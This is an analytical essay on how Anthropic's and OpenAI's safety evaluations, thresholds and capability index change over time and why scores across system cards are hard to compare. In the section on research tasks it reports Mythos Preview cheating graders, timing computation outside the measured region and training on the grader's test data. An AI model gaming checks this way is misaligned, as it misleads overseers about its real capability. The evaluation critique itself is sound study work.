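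Chance could explain some of this, because Anthropic reported the best of five attempts for Opus 4.6 and, as on its other biology tests, the highest score across snapshots. Anthropic also labels the statistic differently, using "max of 5" and "pass@5" in the Opus 4.5 card and "end-to-end score" for Mythos Preview. Differences of two or three points on these tasks, including the two points that put Mythos Preview above the threshold, are therefore weak evidence.

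The second long-form task is also nearing saturation. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 on one of its two components, so only the other can still distinguish them.

These results now have little effect on Anthropic's decisions, because the company already treats its leading models as if they could help a person with basic training produce a known weapon, and it applies the corresponding safeguards by default. Anthropic writes that it has therefore focused on tests for novel weapons. A higher virology score would not change the safeguards, but outsiders could still use it to judge how fast the models' knowledge is growing.

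### The virology protocol trial

Among the studies with human participants, the virology protocol uplift trial comes closest to a series. Biologists with doctorates write a complete laboratory protocol, either with a model's help or with only the internet. Graders score the protocol on a 96-point rubric that includes 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Model used | Mean critical failures | Mean score | Days allowed | Participants with model | Control group |
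|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 8.4 | 0.50 | 2 | not stated | not stated |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.61 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.52 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Mythos Preview | 4.3 | not in text | 3 | 12 | the same 6 |

The trial cannot establish that Opus 4.6 was a step back from Opus 4.5, as the results first suggest, partly because the groups worked under different conditions. Among the three Opus groups, those with more days made fewer critical failures, so the time allowed could explain their order even if the models were equally good. The working hours were the same from Opus 4.5 onwards, but spreading them over four days gives people more time to think between sessions.

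Control groups can correct for such differences. In November, Anthropic noticed that the control group in the Opus 4.5 trial had scored higher than the one in the Opus 4 trial, and attributed this to the extra days. It therefore divided each model group's score by its control group's score. The model group's raw score had risen 34% from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, but the ratio rose only 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97. Anthropic gives no such ratio in the text of the cards for Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, and a ratio based on the average of six control participants would be unreliable.

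With groups this small, the difference between them could also be due to chance. The best protocol written with Opus 4.6 had two critical failures, compared with the group's mean of 6.6. With ten participants, one result that far from the mean implies a standard deviation of at least 1.6. Even if everyone in the Opus 4.5 group had made the same number of failures, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 1.2 failures either way. The observed difference is 1.0, so the interval includes zero.

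Anthropic also revised its published results for Opus 4.5 without explanation, from a mean score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures to 0.61 and 5.6 in the next card. The drop in the mean score is nearly two thirds as large as the remaining gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Other tests do not show a general decline. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on one long-form virology task but better on creative biology and on the computational tasks, if their scoring can be trusted. In a separate creative biology uplift trial, Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the two models.

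The drop in critical failures from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview has better support. Both groups had three days, and the mean fell by 2.3. If the standard deviation was 2 in both groups, the 95% interval would extend about 1.8 either way, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. Anthropic claims a significant difference only between Mythos Preview and the internet-only group. It also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own, with a wider set of tools, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures.

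Anthropic changed its threshold for an important result between these trials. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it had registered a threshold of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, which it lowered to 1.8 in the Opus 4.6 card. Mythos Preview's 4.3 would have met the original threshold but is far above the new one.

The result probably did not prompt the change. Anthropic had warned in November that it might update the mark, and it announced the stricter one in early February, before it gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. The reason for the change is also sound, since a protocol with four critical failures would not work. But a reader who looks only at whether each model met the mark in force will see no change between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview would have crossed the original mark.

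### From CBRN-4 to CB-2

Anthropic also rewrote the capability thresholds it uses to judge this evidence. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it used CBRN-4, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced two thresholds that cover only chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and is similar to an older threshold for helping people with basic technical training. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic reworded it in May 2026.

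| Threshold | Who receives the help | How much help | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 | moderately resourced state programmes | substantial uplift | not specified |
| CB-2, April 2026 | threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | significant help | far beyond COVID-19 |
| CB-2, May 2026 | a well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | a substitute for one of a few hundred leading specialists | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

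When Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the name, no published test series ended. The US National Nuclear Security Administration had assessed those risks with Anthropic, which did not publish the results.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic acknowledged that on a "very literal reading" of the April wording of CB-2, the model and many others already gave significant help, because they made the relevant people more productive. It had meant a much larger change, such as constant access to a world-leading expert, and it said it would probably revise the text. When it did, it called the new wording a clarification and argued that its earlier reasons for placing models below the threshold still held.

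Good evidence supports this account. Anthropic described the intended standard in April, before it changed the policy, and had set its red-teaming threshold to match. At least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to rate the model's help as comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert gave Mythos Preview's help that rating. The new policy text is also broader in one respect, because it covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19 and not only those far worse.

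But the case also shows a weakness in the threshold as a public commitment. Models had met the threshold as written, and Anthropic then rewrote it to match its intention. Outsiders could have checked the April wording against the evidence, but they had to rely on Anthropic to tell them what it meant. Under the May wording, a model must provide much more help to meet the threshold, so a reader who compares only the verdicts could mistake a stricter definition for a lack of progress. Anthropic judged Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 to be below the threshold for the more dangerous capability, but it applied a different definition each time.

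### The tests after Mythos Preview

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests, arguing that the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview, which had gone through the full set of trials and red teaming. This saves a lot of expert time, but the assessment of the new model then depends on comparing automated scores. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the tests, and Anthropic had to explain why this did not matter.

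On the DNA screening test, Opus 4.8 passed for seven of ten targets and the older Mythos Preview for none. In April, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview performed worse than Opus 4.6 on this test. In May, it attributed the low score mainly to a grading script that had penalised a reasonable approach, but it published no corrected score. A grader that recognises only certain solutions can mark down a newer model for finding a different one, and keeping the test unchanged also keeps that fault. Mythos 5.1 later passed for only one target. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the results indicate whether a design would work.

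The other was the RNA sequence task, which Anthropic had introduced with Mythos Preview. Anthropic developed it with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company that had already given the task to 57 human specialists. A model uses a small set of measurements to predict how well other sequences will function and to design new ones. Anthropic also ran the task on Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview's scores could be compared with theirs from the start.

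On the original prediction score, which covers all test sequences, Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768. Anthropic then added a score for only the top 5% of sequences, on which Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. Anthropic argues that the top sequences matter most because they are the ones a laboratory would develop.

This argument is reasonable, but it supported the conclusion that the newer model was no more dangerous, and Anthropic presented the new measure in the same card as the result that needed explaining. Anthropic reported both scores for both models and kept its benchmarks tied to the original score, so readers can continue the old series and judge the new one, although the new score has no human baseline.

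For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic updated the software for the multimodal virology test so that it could use newer models' reasoning settings. It also published scores from both versions for two models, which allows a limited comparison between the versions. Opus 5 fell from 0.59 on the old version to 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, and the opposite shifts give no sign that the new version is generally easier or harder. But if a software change can move a score by 0.03 or 0.04, the 0.01 difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small to support any conclusions.

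Anthropic is less clear about which snapshots produced the latest scores. It says in one place that it ran all these tests on the final version of Mythos 5.1, and in another that several scores came from an earlier version without safety training. It used the earlier version because refusals were lowering the results, but even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. This may partly explain the drop on the second long-form task from 0.94 for Mythos Preview to 0.87.

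The tests listed for Mythos 5.1 do not include the virology protocol trial. The card instead describes an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams from the generalist ones. This result is directly relevant to whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise, but the exercise produced no count of critical failures to compare with the earlier counts.

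Expert red teamers still rate Anthropic's models on the 0-to-4 scale used for Mythos Preview. Biology experts gave both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Models can improve considerably without changing the median on a five-step scale, and the panels may differ. But some experts tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which is the closest human counterpart to running two models on the same test, and they rated the newer model's help as equal or lower.

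## Anthropic's AI research tasks and the capability index that took over their role

Anthropic stopped basing its judgement on its tests of automated AI research when models saturated them, though it kept publishing most of the scores. In April 2026, with Mythos Preview, it introduced a capability index, a single number for each model estimated from many tests placed on a common scale. Anthropic is watching for a feedback loop in which AI models speed up the development of their successors. To detect one, it has to measure whether its models are improving faster than before, not only whether each model beats the last.

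### Tasks with human-time marks

The research tasks are small samples of the work that goes into building AI. In the kernel task, a model speeds up a short program that does one of the heavy calculations in AI. In other tasks, it writes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run), forecasts a series of numbers over time, trains a four-legged robot by trial and error, or speeds up code that trains a language model. A second internal suite contributes a single score.

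For most tasks, Anthropic states how many hours of human work a given score corresponds to. On the kernel task, a fourfold speedup equals one hour of work, a 200-fold speedup eight hours, and a 300-fold speedup forty hours. These equivalents made the suite usable as a rule-out test.

Anthropic published the scores for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in April and the rest in July with Opus 5. The kernel scores use the standard scaffold.

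| Task and score | Human-time marks | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, best speedup | 4× = 1 h, 200× = 8 h, 300× = 40 h | 252× | 190× | 399× | 372× | 431× | 449× |
| Language-model training, mean speedup | 4× = 4–8 h | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 50.7× | 69.6× | 68.5× |
| Forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.3 = 40 h | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 |
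| Four-legged robot, best score | 12 = 4 h | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 24.7 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Compiler, complex tests passed | 90% = 40 h | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% | 85.3% | 80.9% |
| Second internal suite | 0.6, no hours given | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | – | – | – |

In April, Anthropic said that it would stop reporting tasks scored from 0 to 1, because scores on them did not distinguish recent model generations, and would keep the tasks with unbounded scores as a point of comparison. Two tests from the Opus 4.6 card are missing from the April table: a text-based reinforcement learning task and the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. But Anthropic kept the compiler task, which has a maximum score of 100%, and the second internal suite, which also seems to have a maximum. By July it had dropped the second suite, but it was keeping the compiler task because,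 it explained, models had not saturated it.

Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview, "like the models immediately before it", exceeded the marks for top human performance on all these tasks. In Anthropic's own table, however, Mythos Preview passed the 40-hour mark on only two of the three tasks that have one, missing it on the compiler task. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 missed all three. The 40-hour marks therefore still separated Mythos Preview from its predecessors, and no model in the table has reached the compiler mark. Anthropic may still be right to give that mark little weight, since a model that writes mediocre compilers could be very useful in other kinds of research.

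### What unbounded scores can show

Progress on a score with no maximum can be measured in more than one way. The mean speedup in language-model training rose by 17.5 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and by 17.9 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which looks like steady progress. But Opus 4.6's speedup was 2.06 times its predecessor's, while Mythos Preview's was only 1.53 times Opus 4.6's, which looks like a slowdown. Judging whether progress is accelerating therefore requires choosing between differences and ratios, and the task itself provides no basis for that choice.

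Human working time would be a more meaningful scale, but the marks stop at forty hours. Mythos Preview's kernel score of 399 and Opus 5's 449 are both beyond the last mark, so the table does not show how much human work separates them.

Such scores can also level off, because there is a limit to how fast any piece of code can run. On language-model training, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 scored almost the same. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic added a harder version that starts from code someone has already optimised, and ran Mythos 5 on it too. Opus 5 reached a 14.2-fold speedup on this version and Mythos 5 an 8.4-fold speedup, a difference of a factor of 1.7. Having both models' scores on both versions helps readers relate the old results to the new ones, but Opus 4.7 has no score on the harder version. The prompt also changed between versions. Anthropic lists the same human-time mark for both, which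 is hard to believe, because a fourfold speedup should take longer when the easy improvements are already in place.

The kernel score fell from 252 for Opus 4.5 to 190 for Opus 4.6, although Anthropic considers the newer model an upgrade in almost all respects. The score comes from each model's best run, and the table does not give the number of runs. With the experimental scaffold described earlier, Opus 4.6 reached 427, close to the 431 that Mythos 5 reached with the standard scaffold. By the human-time marks, switching from the standard scaffold to the experimental one took Opus 4.6 from less than eight hours' worth of work to more than forty.

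Opus 4.6's scores also come from Anthropic's rerun without the context-length fault. The April table leaves out the old scores, so readers need the February card to see how much the fault mattered.

Cheating is another source of error. Mythos Preview used two tricks Anthropic had not seen in these tests. In the training task, it moved the computation out of the part of the program that the grader timed. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on that data. Anthropic excluded these runs and had people check every run that produced a top score. The check matters most where only the best run counts, because a single run with an undetected trick would set the record.

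The forecasting scores show that a single task is weak evidence of how the models rank. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 all passed the 40-hour mark, but Opus 5 did worse, with an error of 5.68, about the same as Opus 4.5 eight months earlier. Anthropic reports this result without explaining it. The series also lacks a score for Opus 4.8, because Anthropic included no section on these tasks in that model's card and did not add the model to the July table.

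### Staff surveys and a new threshold

Anthropic had begun to rely less on the tasks before the index existed. In February, it wrote that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set for ruling out dangerous research ability, and that it had based its conclusion mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey. None of the 16 respondents believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level, remote-only research or engineering job at the company, even with the scaffold improvements expected soon.

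In April, one of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. These samples are too small to show a trend. If the respondents were a random sample of staff, none in 16 would be consistent with up to 17% of staff holding the view, and one in 18 with anything from almost none to 27%.

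The two surveys also differed in procedure. At the previous release, the numbers fell after Anthropic clarified the question with respondents. Anthropic did not do this in April, though it expected that the numbers would have fallen again if it had. If the February figure was recorded after such a clarification, the rise from none to one may be due only to the lack of follow-up in April.

Anthropic gave most weight to its daily experience of using the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety framework, concluded from talking to staff and observing their work that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Respondents had said the model was weak at handling ambiguous week-long tasks, checking results and judging which ideas were worth pursuing. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement,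 because the model did so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a test.

Anthropic instead published three examples of failures. In one, Mythos Preview had finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. The 1.4% improvement was noise. This shows a lack of scientific judgement, and also why the best result from repeated runs is a poor basis for comparing models.

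Examples of failure illustrate what a model lacks, but Anthropic chose them from internal reports, so they don't show how often such failures happen or whether they are becoming rarer. One outside test compared two models directly. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find, build and test Mythos Preview's four insights. However, the problem was unusually easy to verify, which suits a model better than most research does.

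The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release that model in February but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5. To make the subjective judgement matter less, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it believed the model had crossed the threshold.

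The threshold changed between the two surveys. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used AI R&D-4, which a model met if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Version 3 of the safety framework has two thresholds on related subjects. One, on sabotage, covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and covertly to some degree. Anthropic calls this threshold similar in spirit to AI R&D-4 and considers that Mythos Preview and some earlier models meet it.

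A model can meet the other threshold, for automated research, in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or it could dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview met neither condition, but it was less confident in this judgment than for any earlier model.

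Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold in February. In April, it judged Mythos Preview to be above one threshold and below another. These verdicts don't show whether Mythos Preview could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The survey of 18 people comes closest to answering that, because it included a question close to the old threshold, which Anthropic had since replaced.

The index is meant to help detect whether AI is dramatically speeding up the improvement of Anthropic's models. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend would rule this out, because AI cannot be speeding up improvement if the models' general capabilities are not improving faster than before. A faster trend would need further investigation, because more staff, more computing power or better ideas could also be the cause.

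### Item response theory

The index relies on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how able people are from their answers to questions of different difficulty. Its usual formula gives the chance that a test-taker, here a model, answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of success, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the probability of success rises as ability passes difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

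Suppose two models, with abilities of 1 and 2, both take an easy test with a difficulty of −1 and a hard test with a difficulty of 1.5. For simplicity, all questions within a test have the same difficulty, and every question has a discrimination of 2.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 1 | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| Ability 2 | 99.8% | 73.1% |

The models' scores differ by less than 2 points on the easy test and by 46 points on the hard one, although their abilities are the same in both columns.

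In practice, researchers have to estimate the models' abilities from their scores. Errors in those scores affect the estimates far more on the easy test. If the weaker model's score of 98.2% is off by one percentage point in either direction, the estimate of its ability ranges from 0.77 to 1.41. The same error in the stronger model's 73.1% on the hard test moves its estimate only between 1.97 and 2.03.

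The formula can also change whether progress appears to have sped up. In the invented example from the beginning, models A, B and C scored 2, 9 and 31 on the new test, so the gain from B to C looked three times as large as the gain from A to B. Under the formula, equal steps in ability produce equal steps in the logarithm of the odds of success. On that scale the three models are at −3.89, −2.31 and −0.80, so the gains are 1.58 and 1.51, and progress looks steady.

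This result depends on the shape of the curve and on A's very low score. If A had solved one more task out of a hundred, the first gain would have been about 1.2, and if it had solved one fewer, about 2.3. Item response theory provides a consistent way to choose a scale, but it does not prove that the scale is right.

### Epoch's index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI progress, applied the same curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model's average score on a benchmark replaces P, and each benchmark gets one difficulty and one slope. This lets them include benchmarks whose question-level results are unpublished. However, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions.

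The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about 81% of the possible combinations were missing. The method works despite these gaps if enough models have taken more than one benchmark, and the researchers excluded models with scores on three or fewer. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so the researchers fixed the difficulty of one old benchmark at zero.

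Epoch's Capabilities Index applies this method to regularly updated data and rescales the resulting values. It can place two models on the same scale even if they have no test in common, provided that other models and tests connect them.

The connection is weakest at the frontier. The researchers think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks slightly, because few models have done well on them yet. Most scores on these benchmarks lie near the bottom of the curve, which is almost flat there, so a wide range of difficulty estimates fits them about equally well.

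This could also distort estimates of new models' abilities. If a test is rated harder than it is, the first model to do well on it will be rated too highly, and its rating may fall once other models have taken the test. A new model could therefore appear to break the trend only because it took the test before the others.

### Anthropic's version and the bend at Mythos Preview

Anthropic adapted Epoch's software and combined Epoch's data with its own. Its version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. It treats the same model under different settings, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, as separate models. Only a few benchmarks and models connect the internal data to the external data, so Anthropic warns against comparing its values directly with Epoch's.

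Most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide margin of error. As in the example above, an easy test gives little information about an able model. Even after the index replaced individual saturated tests, Anthropic still needed tests hard enough to measure its newest model.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic uses each model's best setting and keeps only the models that advanced its own frontier. It fits one straight line to the earlier part of the trend and another to the later part, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that the pace doubled. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

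Such a spread is unsurprising with so few models. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic put the earlier slope at about 13.6 points a year, based on eight frontier models. If the later line runs only from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which came out two months apart, a 4-point error in either model's value would change the later slope by about 24 points a year, which is more than the entire earlier slope.

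*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had tested how often a similar procedure gives a false alarm. In simulated data with constant progress, the procedure found an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. The paper recommends using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. Its procedure finds its own breakpoint, whereas Anthropic chose three, so the false alarm rate does not apply exactly to Anthropic's method, but it does show that a ratio above 2 is weak evidence on its own.

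Anthropic ran its own checks by refitting the lines without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models. It describes the ratio as relatively stable but also says that the size of the bend varied significantly with these changes. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each past release to see whether every new model seems to break the trend when it first appears. This would be a good test for the bias from overestimated difficulty, but Anthropic does not state the result.

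Anthropic had introduced the index to rule out acceleration, but on its first use it showed an upward bend. The company then had to use other evidence to argue that AI was not the cause. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people responsible for the advances it could identify, who said that AI models had given no significant help. Anthropic shared more detail with external reviewers but withheld it from the public because the research was sensitive, so the public cannot check this part of the argument.

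Anthropic also pointed out that Mythos Preview could not have caused the bend, because any AI that helped build it must have been an earlier model. This limits the index as a test for a release decision, since the effect of Mythos Preview on the pace of research can appear only in the scores of later models.

A further argument concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated how much Mythos Preview multiplied their output compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Anthropic believes this less than doubles overall progress, because experiments also need computing power, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity and doubles at a 40-fold uplift, a fourfold uplift makes it about 30% faster. The estimate depends on how closely progress follows output per researcher,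 and Anthropic gives no figure for that in the card.

Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind, such as reliable work on an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it checked only positive claims, so it would not have noticed contributions that staff had underestimated. Together, these arguments make an AI-driven doubling unlikely, but they require much more trust in Anthropic than results from the old tasks did.

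### The index in later cards

By July, Anthropic had scored newer models on the index. Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). The scale is fixed so that Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, scores 130. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had been on the trend from before Mythos Preview, and Opus 5 was the first Opus model above that trend. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further acceleration.

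Opus 5 has the highest index value Anthropic has measured, but the company treated it as a model that did not advance the frontier and left it out of the slope calculation. This choice is defensible because Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 is far smaller than the margin of error. The omission also does not seem to hide an acceleration. A gain of 0.8 points in the six weeks between the two releases corresponds to about 6.5 points a year, so including Opus 5 would probably have made the recent slope less steep.

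Still, the intervals are wide compared with the time between releases. At the earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, 4 points represent about three and a half months of progress, about the time between the releases of Mythos Preview and Opus 5. The index can show large improvements over a year or two, but it cannot yet reliably show whether the pace changed within a few months, which Anthropic would want to know early if a feedback loop had begun.

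Anthropic supplements the index with internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, which it publishes only in part, for competitive reasons. It says they show meaningful acceleration, mainly in engineering and less in research judgement, but no sustained doubling of progress. The measures also showed no jump in AI use when Opus 5 arrived. The July card still includes the research tasks for comparison with older models, but Anthropic says its conclusion does not depend on them.

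### How far the index restores comparability

An index's main advantage is letting a developer replace tests without ending the series. Opus 5's value comes from 40 benchmarks and Mythos 5's from 67, and the method still puts both on one scale. Newer data also improve the estimates for older models, which don't have to be run again.

But index values should be compared only if they come from the same calculation. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, which shifts the values of old models. It says that these shifts are well within the margins of error, but they could still be large relative to the gap between two successive models. The difference between a value in the April card and one in the July card therefore reflects both the change in the models and the change in the estimates.

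Epoch has published its code, and anyone can apply it to public scores. But Anthropic's index values depend mostly on benchmarks that it does not publish, so nobody outside the company can check a score, remove a faulty test or recalculate the slope ratio. The research tasks were easier to follow because readers could see each score and notice that the kernel score had fallen, a drop that an index value would have hidden.

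Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as the greatest uncertainty and says another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It uses the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks, which avoids picking tests to suit a conclusion but favours whatever its teams already measure. Its margins of error come from 100 recalculations, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks. They reflect how much the result depends on individual tests in the collection, but not how it would change if the collection included other types of test.

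*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* randomly dropped benchmarks from Epoch's public data, and its estimate of long-run progress stayed close to 0.55 units a year on its own scale. Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading developers report results than on other benchmarks, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. These checks support the long-run trend in public data, but they do not show whether a private index can measure a change of pace at its newest model.

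An index also needs overlap between old and new tests, and retiring tests can reduce that overlap. In the Opus 5 card, for example, Anthropic dropped CyberGym because it considered the test saturated. A retired test's old scores remain in the data, but the test no longer connects new models to old ones. If a developer replaced most of its tests at once and ran few models on both sets, the index would still produce a value for every model, but the comparison between generations would depend on a few scores.

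Even a precise index would measure general ability, while safety thresholds concern specific abilities. Epoch's researchers note that models have different strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that uses images. Automated research requires skills that ordinary benchmarks may miss, including the judgement and persistence that Anthropic's staff found lacking in Mythos Preview. A model could gain many index points by answering harder questions without becoming much better at running a research project.

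Opus 5 and Mythos 5 show how much two models with nearly the same index value can differ. Anthropic found Opus 5 substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws, although Opus 5 did better at speeding up already optimised training code. In a small experiment on planning biological research, each model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to one protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its single run. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs at different effort settings. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one, after giving up on part of the goal, and none in the other.

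## OpenAI's content tests and Preparedness tests since o3

Anthropic built an index to connect scores from different tests. OpenAI more often runs a few older models on each new test and publishes their scores beside the new model's. This gives readers a sound comparison between neighbouring models within one system card. Comparing scores across several cards is harder, because OpenAI changes its tests often. OpenAI itself ran twelve dangerous-capability tests for o3's system card, and only two still had the same questions eleven months later.

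The disallowed-content tests in the cards measure how often a model avoids producing material that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as threats or instructions for self-harm, so higher scores are better. Preparedness tests measure dangerous capabilities, so a high score is a warning. They are named after OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

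### From the Standard evaluation to the Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's (2024) card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini is dated March 2024 on the company's website, although both models came out in April 2025. It contains two content tests, a Standard evaluation and a harder Challenging one. In both, a grading program checks each response against OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of responses that do not violate them. On the Standard evaluation, o3 scored 1.00 after rounding in 11 of 13 categories, which left almost no room for a later model to do better.

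OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs programs on a user's behalf, in July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) called the Standard evaluation "relatively saturated" and introduced the Production Benchmarks, which use longer conversations that resemble real use. The card left the Challenging evaluation out of its content tests without giving a reason.

The table shows the six categories that have an o3 score on all three tests. The Standard and Challenging scores come from the o3 card and the Production scores from the ChatGPT agent card.

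| Category | o3, Standard | o3, Challenging | o3, Production | ChatGPT agent, Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.672 | 0.803 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.779 | 0.854 |
| Threatening hate | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.746 | 0.891 |
| Non-violent illicit acts | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.739 | 0.826 |
| Violent illicit acts | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.838 | 0.933 |
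| Self-harm instructions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.894 | 0.947 |

The ChatGPT agent system card reports scores on both the old test, the Standard evaluation, and the new one, the Production Benchmarks. On sexual content involving minors, ChatGPT agent scored 1.000 on the old test and 0.854 on the new one. Because both scores are for the same model, the drop of almost 15 points reflects harder prompts, not a less safe model. Someone who saw only o3's 1.00 from April and ChatGPT agent's 0.854 from July would conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse at refusing such requests, but on the new test ChatGPT agent did better than o3 in all eleven categories.

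OpenAI also compared o3 with ChatGPT agent on the old test and found them level. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) compares o3 with gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5's reasoning version, on both tests. At least three models therefore have scores on both tests, but like model C in the invented example, they are of little use for relating the two sets of scores, because all of them scored close to 1.00 on the old test. Their results show little more than that the new test is harder.

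OpenAI's choice of new prompts also affects comparisons between models. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI wrote that it had built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Such a test includes prompts that the older models fail, but few that only a newer model would fail. A new model that is no safer overall, but fails on different prompts, will therefore tend to score higher than its predecessor. Rerunning the older model does not remove this bias, because the prompts stay the same.

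OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a similar effect. One test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, used attacks that other models had developed against earlier GPT models. OpenAI writes that it therefore expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to have lower refusal rates. Astra's lead on this test partly reflects how closely the attacks were tailored to its predecessors.

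OpenAI published the Standard evaluation beside its successor in the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 cards, and announced in both that it would soon stop publishing the older test. This overlap lasted about a month. In an addendum comparing the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI already put the content results under the heading of the Production Benchmarks. By the GPT-5.1 card, in November 2025, it called the Standard evaluation an earlier test.

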